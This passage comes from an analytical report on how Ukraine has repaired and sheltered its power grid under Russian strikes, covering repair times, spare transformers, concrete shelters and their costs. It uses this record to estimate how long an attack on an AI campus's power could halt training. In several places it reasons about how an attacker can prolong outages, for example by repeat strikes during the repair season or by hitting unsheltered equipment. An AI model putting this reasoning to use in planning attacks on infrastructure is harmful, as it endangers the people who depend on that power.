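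Ukrenergo board member Ivan Yuryk said in November 2026 that crews can fix much of the damage from missiles and drones in two or three hours if Russia doesn't strike again, according to *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях* (Журавльов, 2026). But replacing a wrecked transformer typically takes weeks to months, even with a spare available, because the crew has to move a machine that may weigh more than a hundred tons, rebuild what stood around it, fill it with oil and test the insulation.

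The table gives times for each kind of work. The four-day figure comes from *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026), and the forecast for Kharkiv is from Interfax-Ukraine's *Restoration of power supply in Kharkiv may take one-two weeks*. The estimate for generating units is from an interview with a DTEK executive in S&P Global (2024).

| Work | Time | Circumstances |
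|---|---|---|
| Switching and bypass | Minutes to hours | A second route exists |
| Patching a substation | 2–3 hours | Common damage, no repeat strike |
| Repairing local supply | 4 days | Around Kyiv in November 2026, with strikes continuing |
| Restoring a city's normal supply | 7–14 days | Forecast for Kharkiv in March 2024, assuming no major new damage |
| Installing a spare transformer | Weeks to months | Spare already in the country |
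| Rebuilding a badly damaged generating unit | 9–12 months or more | DTEK's coal plants in 2024 |
| Buying a new large transformer | 2–4 years | Ordered in 2026 |

### The repair season of 2023

Ukraine's most successful repairs came in 2023, when Russia launched far fewer massive attacks on the grid than in late 2022. By November 17, Ukrenergo had restored operation at 95 percent of its substations, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Ukrenergo restores operation of 95% of electrical substations* (2023). It had also repaired or rebuilt 5,000 kilometers of high-voltage line, between a quarter and a third of its overhead lines. Kudrytskyi, who still ran the company, said the work had taken eight or nine months.

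Kudrytskyi gave a second measure of progress earlier that season, reported in Mind's *Ukrenergo has restored 56 transformer substations, with 7 more currently undergoing repairs*. The headline's "transformer substations" are almost certainly single transformers, because the total of 63 is far more than the 41 substations that the United Nations had counted as damaged. Kudrytskyi also promised another 20 "units of transformer equipment" as a reserve, which fits the same interpretation. If so, Ukrenergo had restored almost nine in ten of the transformers on its repair list before the cold arrived.

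Most of the damaged substations were already partly working by the end of the first winter, so much of the summer's effort went into restoring the spare capacity that the bombing had used up. Kudrytskyi called his aim the "gold standard", a grid on which customers don't notice when a high-voltage line fails, as the N-1 rule requires in peacetime.

Ukraine's experience in 2023 shows that an attacker who wants to delay a rival's AI project by more than a few months has to keep striking through the repair season.

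### Spare capacity, crews and donors

Ukraine entered the war with far more power equipment than it needed. Soviet planners had sized the system for heavy industry, much of which later shrank or closed. Jermalavičius and colleagues put the capacity of the plants on the grid at about 37 gigawatts in February 2022, roughly twice the peak demand of recent winters. Substations and lines also had spare capacity, so when one transformer went out, its neighbors could often take over the load. Demand fell during the war, which freed more capacity. A region where data centers wait years for a grid connection has much less to spare, so its grid operators would have fewer ways to reroute power after the same amount of damage.

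Skilled workers mattered as much as spare capacity. Ukraine's energy companies employ their own repair crews and enlarged them quickly after the invasion. The law exempts some of their staff from conscription. Ukrenergo called its thousands of engineers and technicians the decisive factor in quick repairs. Local network companies also send crews and equipment to one another's regions. Jermalavičius and colleagues advise other countries to keep such expertise in-house despite peacetime pressure to outsource it. Even Ukraine was running short of workers by late 2026, when Журавльов reported Yuryk's complaint of too few contractors for repair and protection work.

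The crews need parts. Energy companies had stockpiled some just before the invasion, and in 2023 Ukrenergo increased its emergency stock to 3.5 times the previous year's level. The government now requires energy companies to maintain a repair reserve, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. The ministry told ZN.UA, for *What Ukraine's Energy System Got Done This Summer* (2026), that the numbers of transformers and autotransformers in stock were restricted information.

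Foreign donors supplied much of the equipment Ukraine lacked. The Ukraine Energy Support Fund, a European scheme that buys equipment with donors' money, had supplied more than €1 billion worth by the end of 2024. By February 2026, Ukraine had received a total of 27,000 tons of energy equipment from its partners, according to its Ministry of Energy (2026). Ukrenergo alone has received more than €1 billion in grants and still more in loans, and spends the money mainly on its emergency stock.

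But donated equipment often didn't match what Ukraine needed. Most of continental Europe's long-distance lines run at 400 or 220 kilovolts, and Ukraine's at 330 and 750, so a European company's spare autotransformer is unlikely to fit without changes. Some donors would give only transformers, or only equipment for renewable energy. Officials had to check that companies weren't presenting their modernization plans as emergencies, and at first they had no procedure for collecting requests or clearing taxes on deliveries. ZN.UA reports that in many towns donated generating equipment sat in warehouses or outdoors for years, until the winter of 2025–26 frightened local officials into using it. The government has since simplified permits, and Ukraine's Ministry of Energy says each stage of approval for connecting backup equipment is now limited to two days.

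An AI company with a damaged campus would have more money than a Ukrainian utility and could probably choose its replacement equipment more carefully, but it would still need people who know how to install it. A company that relies on its utility or a manufacturer for installation might have to wait, especially if the attack had also cut power to a city.

### Imports from Europe

In March 2022, weeks after the invasion, Ukraine synchronized its grid with continental Europe's. This let it import electricity from power plants that Russia could not bomb without attacking NATO members. The link initially had a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. European operators raised the limit to 1.7 gigawatts in November 2023, and Jermalavičius and colleagues report that the lines could carry 2.2 gigawatts by December 2024. NV's *Ukraine repairs third of damage done to energy system* (2026) describes a later increase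 from 1.7 to 2.45 gigawatts. These figures seem inconsistent, probably because some refer to what the lines can carry and others to what the operators allow.

In January 2026 Ukraine had about 11 gigawatts of generating capacity against peak consumption of 18 gigawatts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026). Imports at the new limit of 2.45 gigawatts would have covered about a third of the gap. They helped more once the weather improved. That spring they supplied 12 percent of consumption, and the shortage at peak hours was down to about 1 gigawatt, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

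Ukraine has also left some of its import capacity unused. In July 2024, when customers were losing power for up to 12 hours a day, traders didn't fill the lines from Europe because importing would have lost them money. The regulator had capped Ukrainian prices below those in neighboring markets. Neighboring governments have sometimes restricted the flow as well, citing reasons such as fuel shortages or scheduled repairs. Imports also have to cross Ukraine's own damaged network, which limits how much power they can supply to cities in the east. The purported Russian plan for the winter of 2026–27 put cutting off these imports first, which suggests that whoever wrote it thought the imports mattered.

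### Kharkiv and Odesa in spring 2024

Russia's attack of March 22, 2024, cut power to all of Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. Ukrenergo gave priority to critical facilities and left restoring the normal supply scheme for later (UNN, *In Kharkiv, power engineers have developed a two-stage plan to restore power*). Within two days, about 40 percent of households had power again (Ukrainska Pravda, *Thermal power plant and all transformer substations in Kharkiv destroyed*, 2024). A day later, power was back in almost 80 percent of the city (UNN, *In almost 80% of Kharkiv power has already been restored*). By March 26, every critical facility had power, and Kudrytskyi expected normal service within two weeks.

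These percentages count customers with a working connection, even if it could supply very little power. Babel's *Energy workers have fully restored critical infrastructure in all cities* explains that Ukrenergo could again supply every customer, but the damaged substations couldn't transmit enough power to meet everyone's needs. On March 28, residents of Kharkiv and Odesa were getting six to eight hours of electricity a day, according to S&P Global. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kharkiv restores power supply to all critical infrastructure after Russian attacks* (2024) reported that Kudrytskyi hoped to ease the cuts that weekend because a warm spell would reduce demand.

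Odesa is a closer comparison with an AI campus because a single large campus can use as much power as the whole region did. Dmytro Sakharuk, an executive at DTEK, told S&P Global that the region normally used about 350 megawatts and that the attack had destroyed the substations supplying it. Low-voltage lines brought in enough power for water, sewage and hospitals, but too little for industry or households. The same lines would leave a 350-megawatt campus almost entirely without power, even if the utility listed it as reconnected.

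Kharkiv's recovery also took longer than Kudrytskyi had forecast. On March 31 the energy ministry announced that the city had no power restrictions, then corrected itself, saying that hourly blackouts had continued because transmission was unreliable and the city lacked generation of its own (Ukrainska Pravda, *No rolling blackouts in Kharkiv for first time since 22 March*, 2024). The night before, Russia had hit Odesa again and cut off more than 170,000 homes, though crews soon reconnected all but about 10,000.

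A month after the first attack, Kharkiv still depended on electricity from other regions, and about 207,000 homes in the surrounding region had none, according to Gwara Media's *About 207,000 homes in Kharkiv region lost electricity due to Russian attacks*. RBC-Ukraine's *Years needed for energy recovery* reported that restoring the area's own supply would take years. Kharkiv had lost its local power plants and much of the equipment that brought in power from elsewhere, so crews had no good way to make up for either loss.

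### Power plants rebuilt and hit again

In a briefing that spring reported by Ukrinform, the energy analyst Oleksandr Kharchenko said that strikes on the high-voltage network were very painful, but that Ukrenergo had equipment in reserve and more on the way. For generation, he said, "things are bad here". Nobody keeps a spare turbine hall, whereas a network company can stock transformers and use them at several sites.

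DTEK lost half its available generating capacity in the same attack. Sakharuk expected the less damaged units to return within months and the most damaged to take nine to twelve months or more. The equipment would cost at least $200 million. He doubted that suppliers such as Siemens and GE could make it quickly, because it was unusual for them.

He also doubted whether rebuilding made sense. DTEK had spent $110 million the previous winter to restore ten damaged units, and Russia hit several of them again on March 22. He said that fully restoring his two largest damaged plants would be worthwhile only with better air defenses. By August 2024, DTEK said it had brought its thermal plants back "from scratch" 41 times after shelling, a figure that Jermalavičius and colleagues repeat. Some of those were probably restarts after a shutdown rather than complete rebuilds.

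A large AI campus costs far more than $200 million, so money would be less of an obstacle to an AI company than to DTEK. Sakharuk's other problem would remain, because an owner who expects another strike may decide not to rebuild yet, and the threat alone would then prolong the outage.

Ukraine has been looking for secondhand equipment to shorten the wait. It planned to install parts from closed power plants in Lithuania, Germany and Latvia, according to ZN.UA. It is also adding small gas-fired plants. By August 2026, 1.8 gigawatts were in operation, and another 0.8 gigawatts were planned by the end of the year. These plants can keep a neighborhood's heat and water running, but they aren't enough for a city the size of Kyiv.

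### How long a new transformer takes

A country or company without a spare transformer has to join a worldwide queue. Analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) say high-capacity transformers now take up to four years to arrive in the United States. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) reports that the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, said in January 2026 that waits were still up to 40 months.

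Other estimates are lower. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Power Magazine cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which American waits averaged 128 weeks (about two and a half years) for power transformers and 144 weeks (about two and three-quarter years) for those that connect a power plant to the grid. Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates are averages, some are minimums and some are worst cases. A very large unit ordered today will probably take two to four years, although Power Peak Digest reports that a few orders take up to six.

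Buying a large transformer took up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, according to an International Energy Agency survey cited in NS Energy's *Bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades*. Demand for substation transformers in the United States more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, and data center operators are among the buyers competing for factory slots. The AI boom has therefore helped lengthen the wait an AI company would face for new transformers after an attack.

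Waits for transformers are no longer growing much, and they may get shorter as manufacturers open new capacity planned for between 2026 and 2028. A large AI company might also avoid the wait by diverting a transformer it had ordered for another campus, if the voltage and size matched. That would shift part of the delay to the other campus, but the shift may not matter much to a company trying to finish one urgent training run.

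Ukraine cannot count on such luck. Yuryk named the supply of high-voltage equipment as one of Ukrenergo's main bottlenecks. Crews have still completed some large repairs. In April 2026 Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal said that they had repaired transmission transformers equal in capacity to about 30 percent of all those in Latvia's power system, according to *Ukrainian energy workers restore more than 4 GW of generation* (Kyrychenko, 2026). Latvia has fewer than two million people, so this is a modest share of Ukraine's network. Shmyhal may have used the comparison to avoid publishing the actual capacity.

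### When damage comes faster than repair

If Russia disables transformers at a steady rate and repair times stay steady, the average number out of service equals the number disabled per month times the average repair time in months. Suppose an attacker disables ten a month and each takes half a month to repair. On average, five are then out of service. If repairs slow to two months, the average rises to 20 with no increase in attacks. If crews can repair only eight a month, the backlog grows by two every month.

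Spares determine how long repairs take. Ukraine keeps its stock and losses secret, but a hypothetical example shows why a grid can seem to cope well for a long time and then deteriorate quickly. A country with 20 spare transformers that loses four a month beyond repair and receives one new one a month would run out of spares after about seven months. Until then, replacing a transformer would take weeks or months, but afterward it would take as long as the factory needs to build one, which can be years.

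Russia damaged more than 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity between October 2025 and early March 2026, and crews partially restored 3.5 gigawatts, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy. That is roughly 1.8 gigawatts damaged and 0.7 partially restored per month.

The attacks became less of a burden in the spring, but repairs didn't speed up much. Shmyhal reported in August that Ukraine had repaired 4.8 gigawatts since the start of the year, or a little over 0.6 gigawatts a month. This total overlaps with the winter's, and both may include partial repairs and units that Russia hit more than once. Still, at 0.6 to 0.7 gigawatts a month, restoring 9 gigawatts would take more than a year, so a winter like that of 2025–26 does more damage to power plants than Ukraine can repair before the next one. In April the ministry had set a goal of restoring 6 gigawatts before the heating season,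 with 1 gigawatt already done, and Shmyhal said the pace had to increase.

He also said that month that Ukraine had restored 85 percent of "available" capacity at thermal plants and 66 percent at hydroelectric plants. Those figures look better than the overall one, a little over 4 gigawatts restored of the 9 damaged, presumably because "available" leaves out units that Ukraine doesn't expect to bring back soon.

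Transmission recovered better than generation in 2023 because Ukraine had spares and enough time between Russian attacks to make repairs. By late 2026 it had much less time, and Russian strikes were damaging equipment again before crews could finish repairing it, according to *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026). On December 3, Shmyhal counted more than 40 strikes on energy sites since the start of the month and accused Russia of deliberately attacking repair crews with repeat strikes, according to Ukrinform's *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці* (2026).

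Cyberattacks now seem to serve the same purpose. Ukrainian officials say Russian hackers increasingly stay hidden in energy companies' networks to see how quickly repairs are progressing and where replacement parts come from (The Record, *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes*, 2026). If they are right, Russia regards Ukraine's ability to repair the grid as a target in itself.

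Crews restored power to nearly 15 million customers in November, Shmyhal said, a total that probably counts many households several times. Yet on December 4 Ukrenergo extended round-the-clock outage schedules to most regions, according to *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026). Crews can reconnect millions of homes in a month while the electricity supply keeps shrinking. Ukrinform's *Енергетика під ударами* (2026), an analysis from October, adds that a restored power plant is of no use if the network can't carry its electricity to customers.

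The roughly 350 pieces of equipment that Russia destroyed outright in September and October are the more lasting problem, because each loss reduces Ukraine's stock of equipment however fast the crews work. Most of the pieces were probably much smaller than an autotransformer, and Ukraine may have had spares for many of them.

An AI campus depends on only a handful of large transformers, so the number of spares would probably matter more than the repair rate. An owner with one suitable spare and a crew able to install it could shorten an outage from years to weeks or months, unless the attacker struck again.

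## What the transformer shelters stopped

Because a large transformer can take years to replace, Ukraine has tried to protect the ones it has. By October 2025 it had spent more than 40 billion hryvnias, a little under $1 billion, on barriers and concrete shelters at its transmission substations. By then Russia had destroyed one of the 74 autotransformers in concrete shelters. The shelters seem to work well against drones, but they cover only a small part of the grid, and in autumn 2026 Russia was hitting the rest.

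### Three levels of protection

In December 2022 the government told the military's General Staff and the emergency service to design standard structures for the most important substations. They arrived at three levels of protection. The first is sandbags and gabions (wire cages full of stones or sand), which stop fragments. The second is a reinforced-concrete structure around an autotransformer, meant to withstand drones. The third is a much larger permanent structure, meant to survive a direct missile hit.

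The government divided the sites in summer 2023. Ukrenergo took 63 substations and paid for the work mostly with foreign loans and grants. The state's Restoration Agency took 22, failed to interest donors and relied on the state budget. This account comes from *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Business Censor that draws on a parliamentary commission of inquiry. The table combines its figures with the count of first-level sites in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* and converts hryvnias at about 42 to the dollar.

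| Level | Meant to stop | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fragments | 90 sites in 21 regions | – |
| Second | Drones | 74 autotransformers by October 2025, with shelters for 45 more under construction | $1.6–12 million per transformer |
| Third | Direct missile hits | Begun at 22 sites, finished at none | About $106 million per site, on average, in signed contracts |

The price of a second-level shelter depended mainly on who ordered it. Ukrenergo's shelters started at 69 million hryvnias each and rose to an average of about 120 million, while the Restoration Agency paid between 200 and 500 million. The commission concluded that Ukrenergo's prices were roughly at market level and the Agency's three to four times higher. Its chairman, the opposition lawmaker Oleksii Kucherenko, wants the police to investigate.

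Shelter prices at Ukrenergo's sites have since become a problem too. The estimate for one site near Kyiv rose from 88 million hryvnias in 2025 to 420 million in 2026, according to NV's *Price of concrete shelter for Kyiv power site surges to $10M* (2026). Serhiy Nahornyak, a member of parliament's energy committee, has demanded the paperwork. He calls the shelter a completely standard concrete structure and thinks Ukraine could have completed the whole program in one to two years.

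### Why it took so long

Crews have to switch a transformer off before they can safely build a concrete box around it, and the rest of the grid has to carry its load in the meantime. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, Ukrenergo's former head, said there would be no electricity if the company sheltered every transformer at once. It has had to stagger the shutdowns instead. Near the front, air raid alerts also interrupt the work.

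An AI company could avoid this problem at a new campus by building the shelters before it connects the transformers. At an existing campus, it would have to temporarily give up some of its power supply or use a spare transformer to carry the load.

Paperwork caused delays too. Ukrenergo began second-level work in the second half of 2023, but it and the emergency service didn't agree on a full list of requirements until August 2024. The General Staff also kept supplying new data that required design changes. The urgency faded as well, and Oleksandr Kharchenko, the energy analyst, says that "almost everyone relaxed" because Ukraine got through the winter of 2024–25 with so few power cuts.

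If construction started around July 2023, the two builders sheltered fewer than three transformers a month up to October 2025. At that pace the other 45 would be ready in early 2027, but Ukrenergo's current head, Vitalii Zaichenko, promised to finish the key substations in the first half of 2026. His promise looks optimistic in hindsight, since 13 of 19 protection contracts in one of the company's territorial divisions were still incomplete in October 2026 (Попов, 2026, *Захист підстанцій півдня України*).

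### One transformer lost out of 74

Ukrenergo announced in April 2024 that the first two levels of protection had at least halved the consequences of attacks on its substations, a claim that Jermalavičius and colleagues repeat. "Consequences" could mean lost equipment, lost power or repair time. It is also hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the protection, because Russia had just moved its main effort from substations to power plants, which would have reduced the damage to substations anyway.

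Ukrenergo had been building concrete shelters for less than a year by then, so sandbags and gabions probably account for a good part of any improvement. Kharchenko says in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability* that even gabions help, because nearby explosions are always more common than direct hits and their fragments often disable equipment.

The best-known figure comes from Kharchenko, who said that by October 15, 2025, Russia had destroyed one autotransformer among 74 "facilities" with second-level protection, in a direct hit by a heavy missile. He called this 98 percent effectiveness, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025). The 74 is probably the total number of autotransformers in the commission's data. The Restoration Agency had moved 25 into shelters and connected them, and was connecting three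 more. Ukrenergo had connected 44 and was working on two. That would make the "facilities" single transformers, five of which weren't yet in service.

The 98 percent is the share of all sheltered transformers that survived, including any that Russia never attacked, so it doesn't measure a shelter's chance of surviving an attack. Nobody has published the number of attacks on each shelter, but Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads the Restoration Agency, says its shelters have withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. The lost transformer was also one of the Agency's, and one loss against 14 substations that held would be a success rate of about 93 percent. Counting hits instead of substations would raise the rate, because a single site can take many hits. Kharchenko describes one that took 13 in a single attack and kept working.

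According to the commission, Russia destroyed several similar transformers in the second half of 2024 at sites where second-level protection was still unfinished. Over a longer period, it destroyed only one inside a finished concrete shelter. This fits the idea that the concrete prevented losses, but the commission gives no exact number for the unfinished sites, and Russia may have attacked the two groups with different weapons or at different rates.

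Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament in January 2026 that some shelters had survived as many as 20 drone hits and others had survived missile strikes (Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*). These are the best cases, but they suggest that the shelters were still holding up after the heavy attacks of late 2025, which Kharchenko's October count mostly doesn't cover.

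Most of the people who praise the shelters built them, paid for them or want money for more. Shmyhal was prime minister when the program began, and Sukhomlyn's Agency is suspected of overpaying. Kucherenko's commission had no such reason to praise the program. It criticized the prices and the delays, but found only one case in which a missile had broken through a finished second-level shelter and destroyed the transformer. So the low number of losses is probably accurate, at least up to October 2025. The percentage is weak evidence of how a shelter would hold up if Russia concentrated its attacks on it.

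### The dispute over passive protection

The most senior skeptic was Herman Halushchenko, then the energy minister. In September 2024 he said that passive protection was ineffective and that the safety of energy sites depended on air defense, according to a press report that Jermalavičius and colleagues cite. They partly agree, writing that first- and second-level protection cannot be relied on against direct missile hits.

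Halushchenko was speaking after Russia's spring and summer attacks on power plants. The program's shelters could not have prevented most of that damage, because Ukraine had built them around transformers. Dmytro Sakharuk of DTEK, who had no part in the argument over Ukrenergo's shelters, likewise says that air defense may be the only effective protection for thermal plants. Halushchenko's view was reasonable for power plants, but it has held up poorly for transformers under drone attack.

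He also had a stake in the question, since Shmyhal had made him jointly responsible that month for protecting the nuclear plants. The state nuclear company's shelter program later became part of a corruption scandal. Anti-corruption investigators released recordings from 2025 in which people connected with an alleged kickback scheme discuss whether to keep building shelters and how large a cut to take from the contracts.

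*Fighting for the Light*, an August 2024 commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, explains why Ukraine needs both air defense and hardened substations. It puts air defense first but predicts that Russia will find ways around it. When a substation is hardened, Russia has to use more weapons, and more sophisticated ones, to do the same damage. Its supply is limited, so it can damage fewer sites each month. On this view, a shelter is useful even if a determined attacker can destroy the transformer inside, because it gives repair crews more time.

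The program failed outright at third-level protection. The Restoration Agency signed contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias for 22 sites, five times the value of its 22 second-level contracts. Work at most of the sites stopped in summer 2024, and the structures are now 10 to 56 percent complete. Of the 27.8 billion hryvnias the Agency spent on shelters between 2023 and November 2025, at least 16 billion (about $380 million) went to third-level structures, which do not yet protect anything. The Agency spent almost half of that in 2025, after construction had stopped, presumably to settle old bills.

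Officials disagree about whose fault this was. Mustafa Naiiem, who ran the Agency when the work began, resigned in 2024 and complained of "systemic obstruction". Sukhomlyn, his successor, blames unstable funding. Shmyhal said in September 2024 that foreign partners saw no point in paying for every site at once and wanted to see the technology tested first. He said the government hoped to finish one or two sites and mothball the rest. Nahornyak blames the decision to split the building work between Ukrenergo and the Agency, which answered to different ministries.

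Kharchenko thinks nobody should have built third-level protection. He estimates that it costs three or four times as much as the equipment it protects, so the money would be better spent on spares. He also says Ukraine dropped the idea as soon as officials saw the price, which is hard to reconcile with the 16 billion hryvnias spent. His argument is strong for a country with well over a hundred large transformers, but weaker for the owner of an AI campus, who has only a few to protect and loses far more than the price of a transformer during a long outage. Such a company could afford third-level protection for one site at Ukrainian prices. But Ukraine never finished a third-level shelter, so there is no record of whether the design works.

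### A shelter or an interceptor

Shmyhal defends the shelters on cost. He told parliament that a missile for the American Patriot air defense system costs about $3 million, more than a second-level shelter. Ukraine may also need several interceptors to stop one ballistic missile, and any of them can miss.

His claim holds for the cheapest shelters. Ukrenergo's cost an average of 120 million hryvnias, or about $2.9 million, which is almost exactly the price of one Patriot missile. The Restoration Agency's shelters cost as much as two to four missiles, and the disputed one near Kyiv cost as much as more than three. Third-level protection for a single site would cost about as much as 35 missiles.

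Even an expensive shelter can be good value, because it can protect a transformer through more than one attack, while an interceptor can be used only once. A transformer that Russia attacks on five nights needs at least five interceptions but only one shelter. Ukraine can also make its own concrete but must wait for other countries to supply Patriot missiles.

The comparison is still somewhat misleading. Ukraine uses Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which second-level shelters aren't designed to stop, and shoots down most drones with much cheaper weapons. An air defense battery can also protect everything around it, including people, while a shelter protects one transformer. The two are substitutes only where an attacker could use either drones or missiles against the same target and the shelter stops the drones, which are cheaper.

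Second-level shelters for an AI campus with ten large transformers would cost between $16 million and $120 million in total at Ukrainian prices, which is a small sum for such a campus. The campus's owner could pay for the shelters itself, but would have to ask its government for a Patriot battery.

### What has no shelter

Ukrenergo's substations cover 20 to 70 hectares each, so nobody can put a whole site under concrete. Switches, relays and measuring equipment mostly stand in the open around the sheltered transformers. Ukrenergo has started work on what it calls "Level II-plus", which also covers a substation's main control points. It has put the relay equipment underground at three of its 84 substations, and Nahornyak thinks it should do the same at all of them.

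Power lines are even harder to protect because they run for thousands of kilometers. Куриленко (2026) reports in *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо* that Russia has been attacking high-voltage transmission towers and that Ukraine cannot protect the lines completely. The alternative is a grid that crews can repair quickly.

Kudrytskyi argued in November 2025 that sheltering some of the transformers was enough. He said Ukrenergo had 160 to 180 large transformers in government-held territory, more than 70 of them in concrete boxes. Ukrenergo's transformers together can carry two to three times what Ukraine now consumes, so the sheltered ones alone could meet all or nearly all of winter demand (Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025)).

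The arithmetic roughly works. If 70 of 170 transformers survived and all were the same size, Ukraine would keep 41 percent of its capacity, which is 82 percent of demand if capacity was twice demand and 123 percent if it was three times. But the surviving transformers would have to be in the right places, and every line and switch they depend on would have to work. RUSI was much more pessimistic a year earlier. It put transmission capacity at about 56 gigawatts before the invasion, and judged that by August 2024 it had fallen close to what Ukraine's damaged power plants could generate. Ukrenergo has repaired a good deal since then, but has also lost more. Kudrytskyi was also defending his own record, and the blackouts that followed suggest he was too confident.

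Regional networks had hardly any protection until the end of 2025. The companies that run them are funded by a regulated tariff that includes no money for shelters. According to Kharchenko, a director who spent money on shelters anyway would go to prison. The companies' transformers are smaller and easier to replace than Ukrenergo's, but most of the companies keep very few spares. In October 2025, as Russia increasingly hit small substations, the government set aside 5.2 billion hryvnias to protect more than 100 regional sites. Most of the contracts were for 60 to 63 million hryvnias each, and the Restoration Agency promised to finish the work within three months.

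Results have depended heavily on the region. Zaporizhzhia, at the front line, has spent almost 4 billion hryvnias protecting infrastructure in a year and a half, according to Костенко's *На Запоріжжі першими в Україні будують підземний захист трансформаторів* (2026). The regional electricity company has protected over 90 percent of its key sites, according to Капитал's *Україна будує дві перші підземні підстанції для розподілу електроенергії* (2026).

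The same idea went wrong in the Kyiv region, which planned 26 protective structures for 1.8 billion hryvnias and paid 750 million in advance, but had completed none by November 2026. Officials reported that the work was 55 percent done on average, yet the signed records of completed work covered only 15 percent of its value. The General Staff found that some designs didn't account for drones. These figures come from Kucherenko, as reported in *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Дуніна, 2026).

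Whole power plants are too big to shelter. Sukhomlyn estimates that enclosing one large thermal plant would take about five years, cost tens of billions of hryvnias, and require a structure like the one over the ruined reactor at Chornobyl. When Ukrainians asked why nobody had put the plants underground, DTEK answered in December 2026 that it would take a very long time and might not be technically possible (Finance.ua, *Чому не можна «закопати» всі електростанції*, 2026). Owners can still shelter parts of a plant so that some of it keeps running after a strike.

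A company can put a data center campus's transformers in concrete shelters fairly cheaply, but a large on-site gas plant would be about as exposed as DTEK's power plants.

### The first underground substations

Ukraine has begun to bury a few substations instead. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that Ukrenergo finished moving its first substation underground earlier in 2026 and was working on another, at tens of millions of dollars each. Zaporizhzhia is building two underground substations for its regional network. Officials there call theirs the first in Ukraine, probably because they don't count Ukrenergo's, which belongs to the transmission network.

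Ivan Fedorov, who heads the Zaporizhzhia region, explained in Radio Svoboda's *Ключові для Запоріжжя підстанції будуть сховані під землею* why key substations there will go underground. He said surface shelters can stop a Shahed-type drone, but Russia will turn to heavier weapons once it sees that drones aren't working. Jermalavičius and colleagues count underground placement as a form of third-level protection, so Ukraine is in effect trying that abandoned level again, at a handful of sites and at a lower price per site.

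Aris also cites an Ukrenergo estimate that sheltering roughly 100 more substations would cost about $100 million. That is about $1 million each, far too little to bury them, so the estimate must refer to simpler protection. Zaichenko expects moving substations underground to "take years and millions of euros". Nobody has reported how a buried substation fares under attack.

### Where Russia aimed in autumn 2026

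In July 2026 Zaichenko reported that the number of Russian hits on energy sites had risen by 36 percent (24 Канал, *Число поражений выросло на 36%*, 2026). From August to October Russia attacked substations and power lines more often and over a wider area, according to *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України*, an analysis of strike reports by Головінський, Гарасим and Литвинов (2026). On November 13 the prime minister said high-voltage substations were the main target of that night's attack, which did damage in nine regions.

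Nahornyak said that month that Russia no longer tries to break the concrete shelters and instead attacks transformers protected only by sandbags and gabions. He said that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers are in concrete and that Russia is burning the others (Texty's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026)). Ivan Yuryk of Ukrenergo's board said the same month that the autotransformers were fairly well protected. Журавльов reported him saying that Russia now attacks wide areas of a substation to damage as much of the smaller equipment as possible, and that repairs then take a very long time. Katola's *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs* (2026) adds that replacements for this equipment are slow to arrive.

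Nahornyak and Yuryk can't both be right about coverage, unless Yuryk was thinking only of the most important transformers. A year earlier, Zaichenko had put the share at half, and the plan called for 119 shelters, enough for about 70 percent of the roughly 170 transformers in Kudrytskyi's estimate. Nahornyak has visited substations and is angry about the delays, while Yuryk was speaking for the company responsible. Part of the gap may come from what they count. Nahornyak assumes two, three or more transformers at each of 84 substations. At two or three each, the total is about 170 to 250, and a third of that is roughly 55 to 85, which includes the October 2025 figure of 74. If he is right, Ukraine added few shelters in a year.

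Both accounts imply that the shelters changed what Russia targets. This is the best evidence that they work, because an attacker who could easily destroy the transformers inside would have little reason to aim elsewhere. It also means that the survival rate overstates what Ukraine gained, since some sheltered transformers survived because Russia damaged something else instead. If Russia hits an open transformer, the grid may lose just as much. If it hits switches, Ukraine keeps the transformer, which takes years to replace, but the substation may still be out of service for a long time.

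This is consistent with RUSI's argument, which is only that hardening slows the attacker down. By autumn 2026 Russia had many more weapons than in 2024, enough to make up for some of the delay. The shelters did not prevent the long outages of early November. Nahornyak blamed those on damage to the transmission network, and said Ukraine could generate enough electricity but couldn't deliver it. Others put more weight on the shortage of generating capacity.

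The autumn attacks did not clearly overturn the shelters' record, since neither Yuryk nor Nahornyak described new losses inside finished ones. But Kharchenko's count is now more than a year old, and a new one would have to include how many shelters Russia has attacked since. Ukraine has good reason to keep that number secret, because Russia could use it to choose its next targets.

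## How an AI campus gets and keeps its power

When the grid fails, a Ukrainian household usually loses all its electricity, but an AI campus may also have a gas plant, batteries and diesel generators. Its computers might keep running even if an attacker cut every power line to the site. How long they would run varies widely between campuses, and some of the newest have less backup power than an ordinary data center.

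### A load the size of a city

In November 2026 the three largest AI campuses could supply their computing hardware with about 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40 percent at peak, so the largest campus can draw about 1.2 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI, a research group, bases its figures on satellite images, permits and chip counts, and estimates that about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It expects five campuses to be able to supply their computing hardware with more than 1.5 gigawatts each by 2028.

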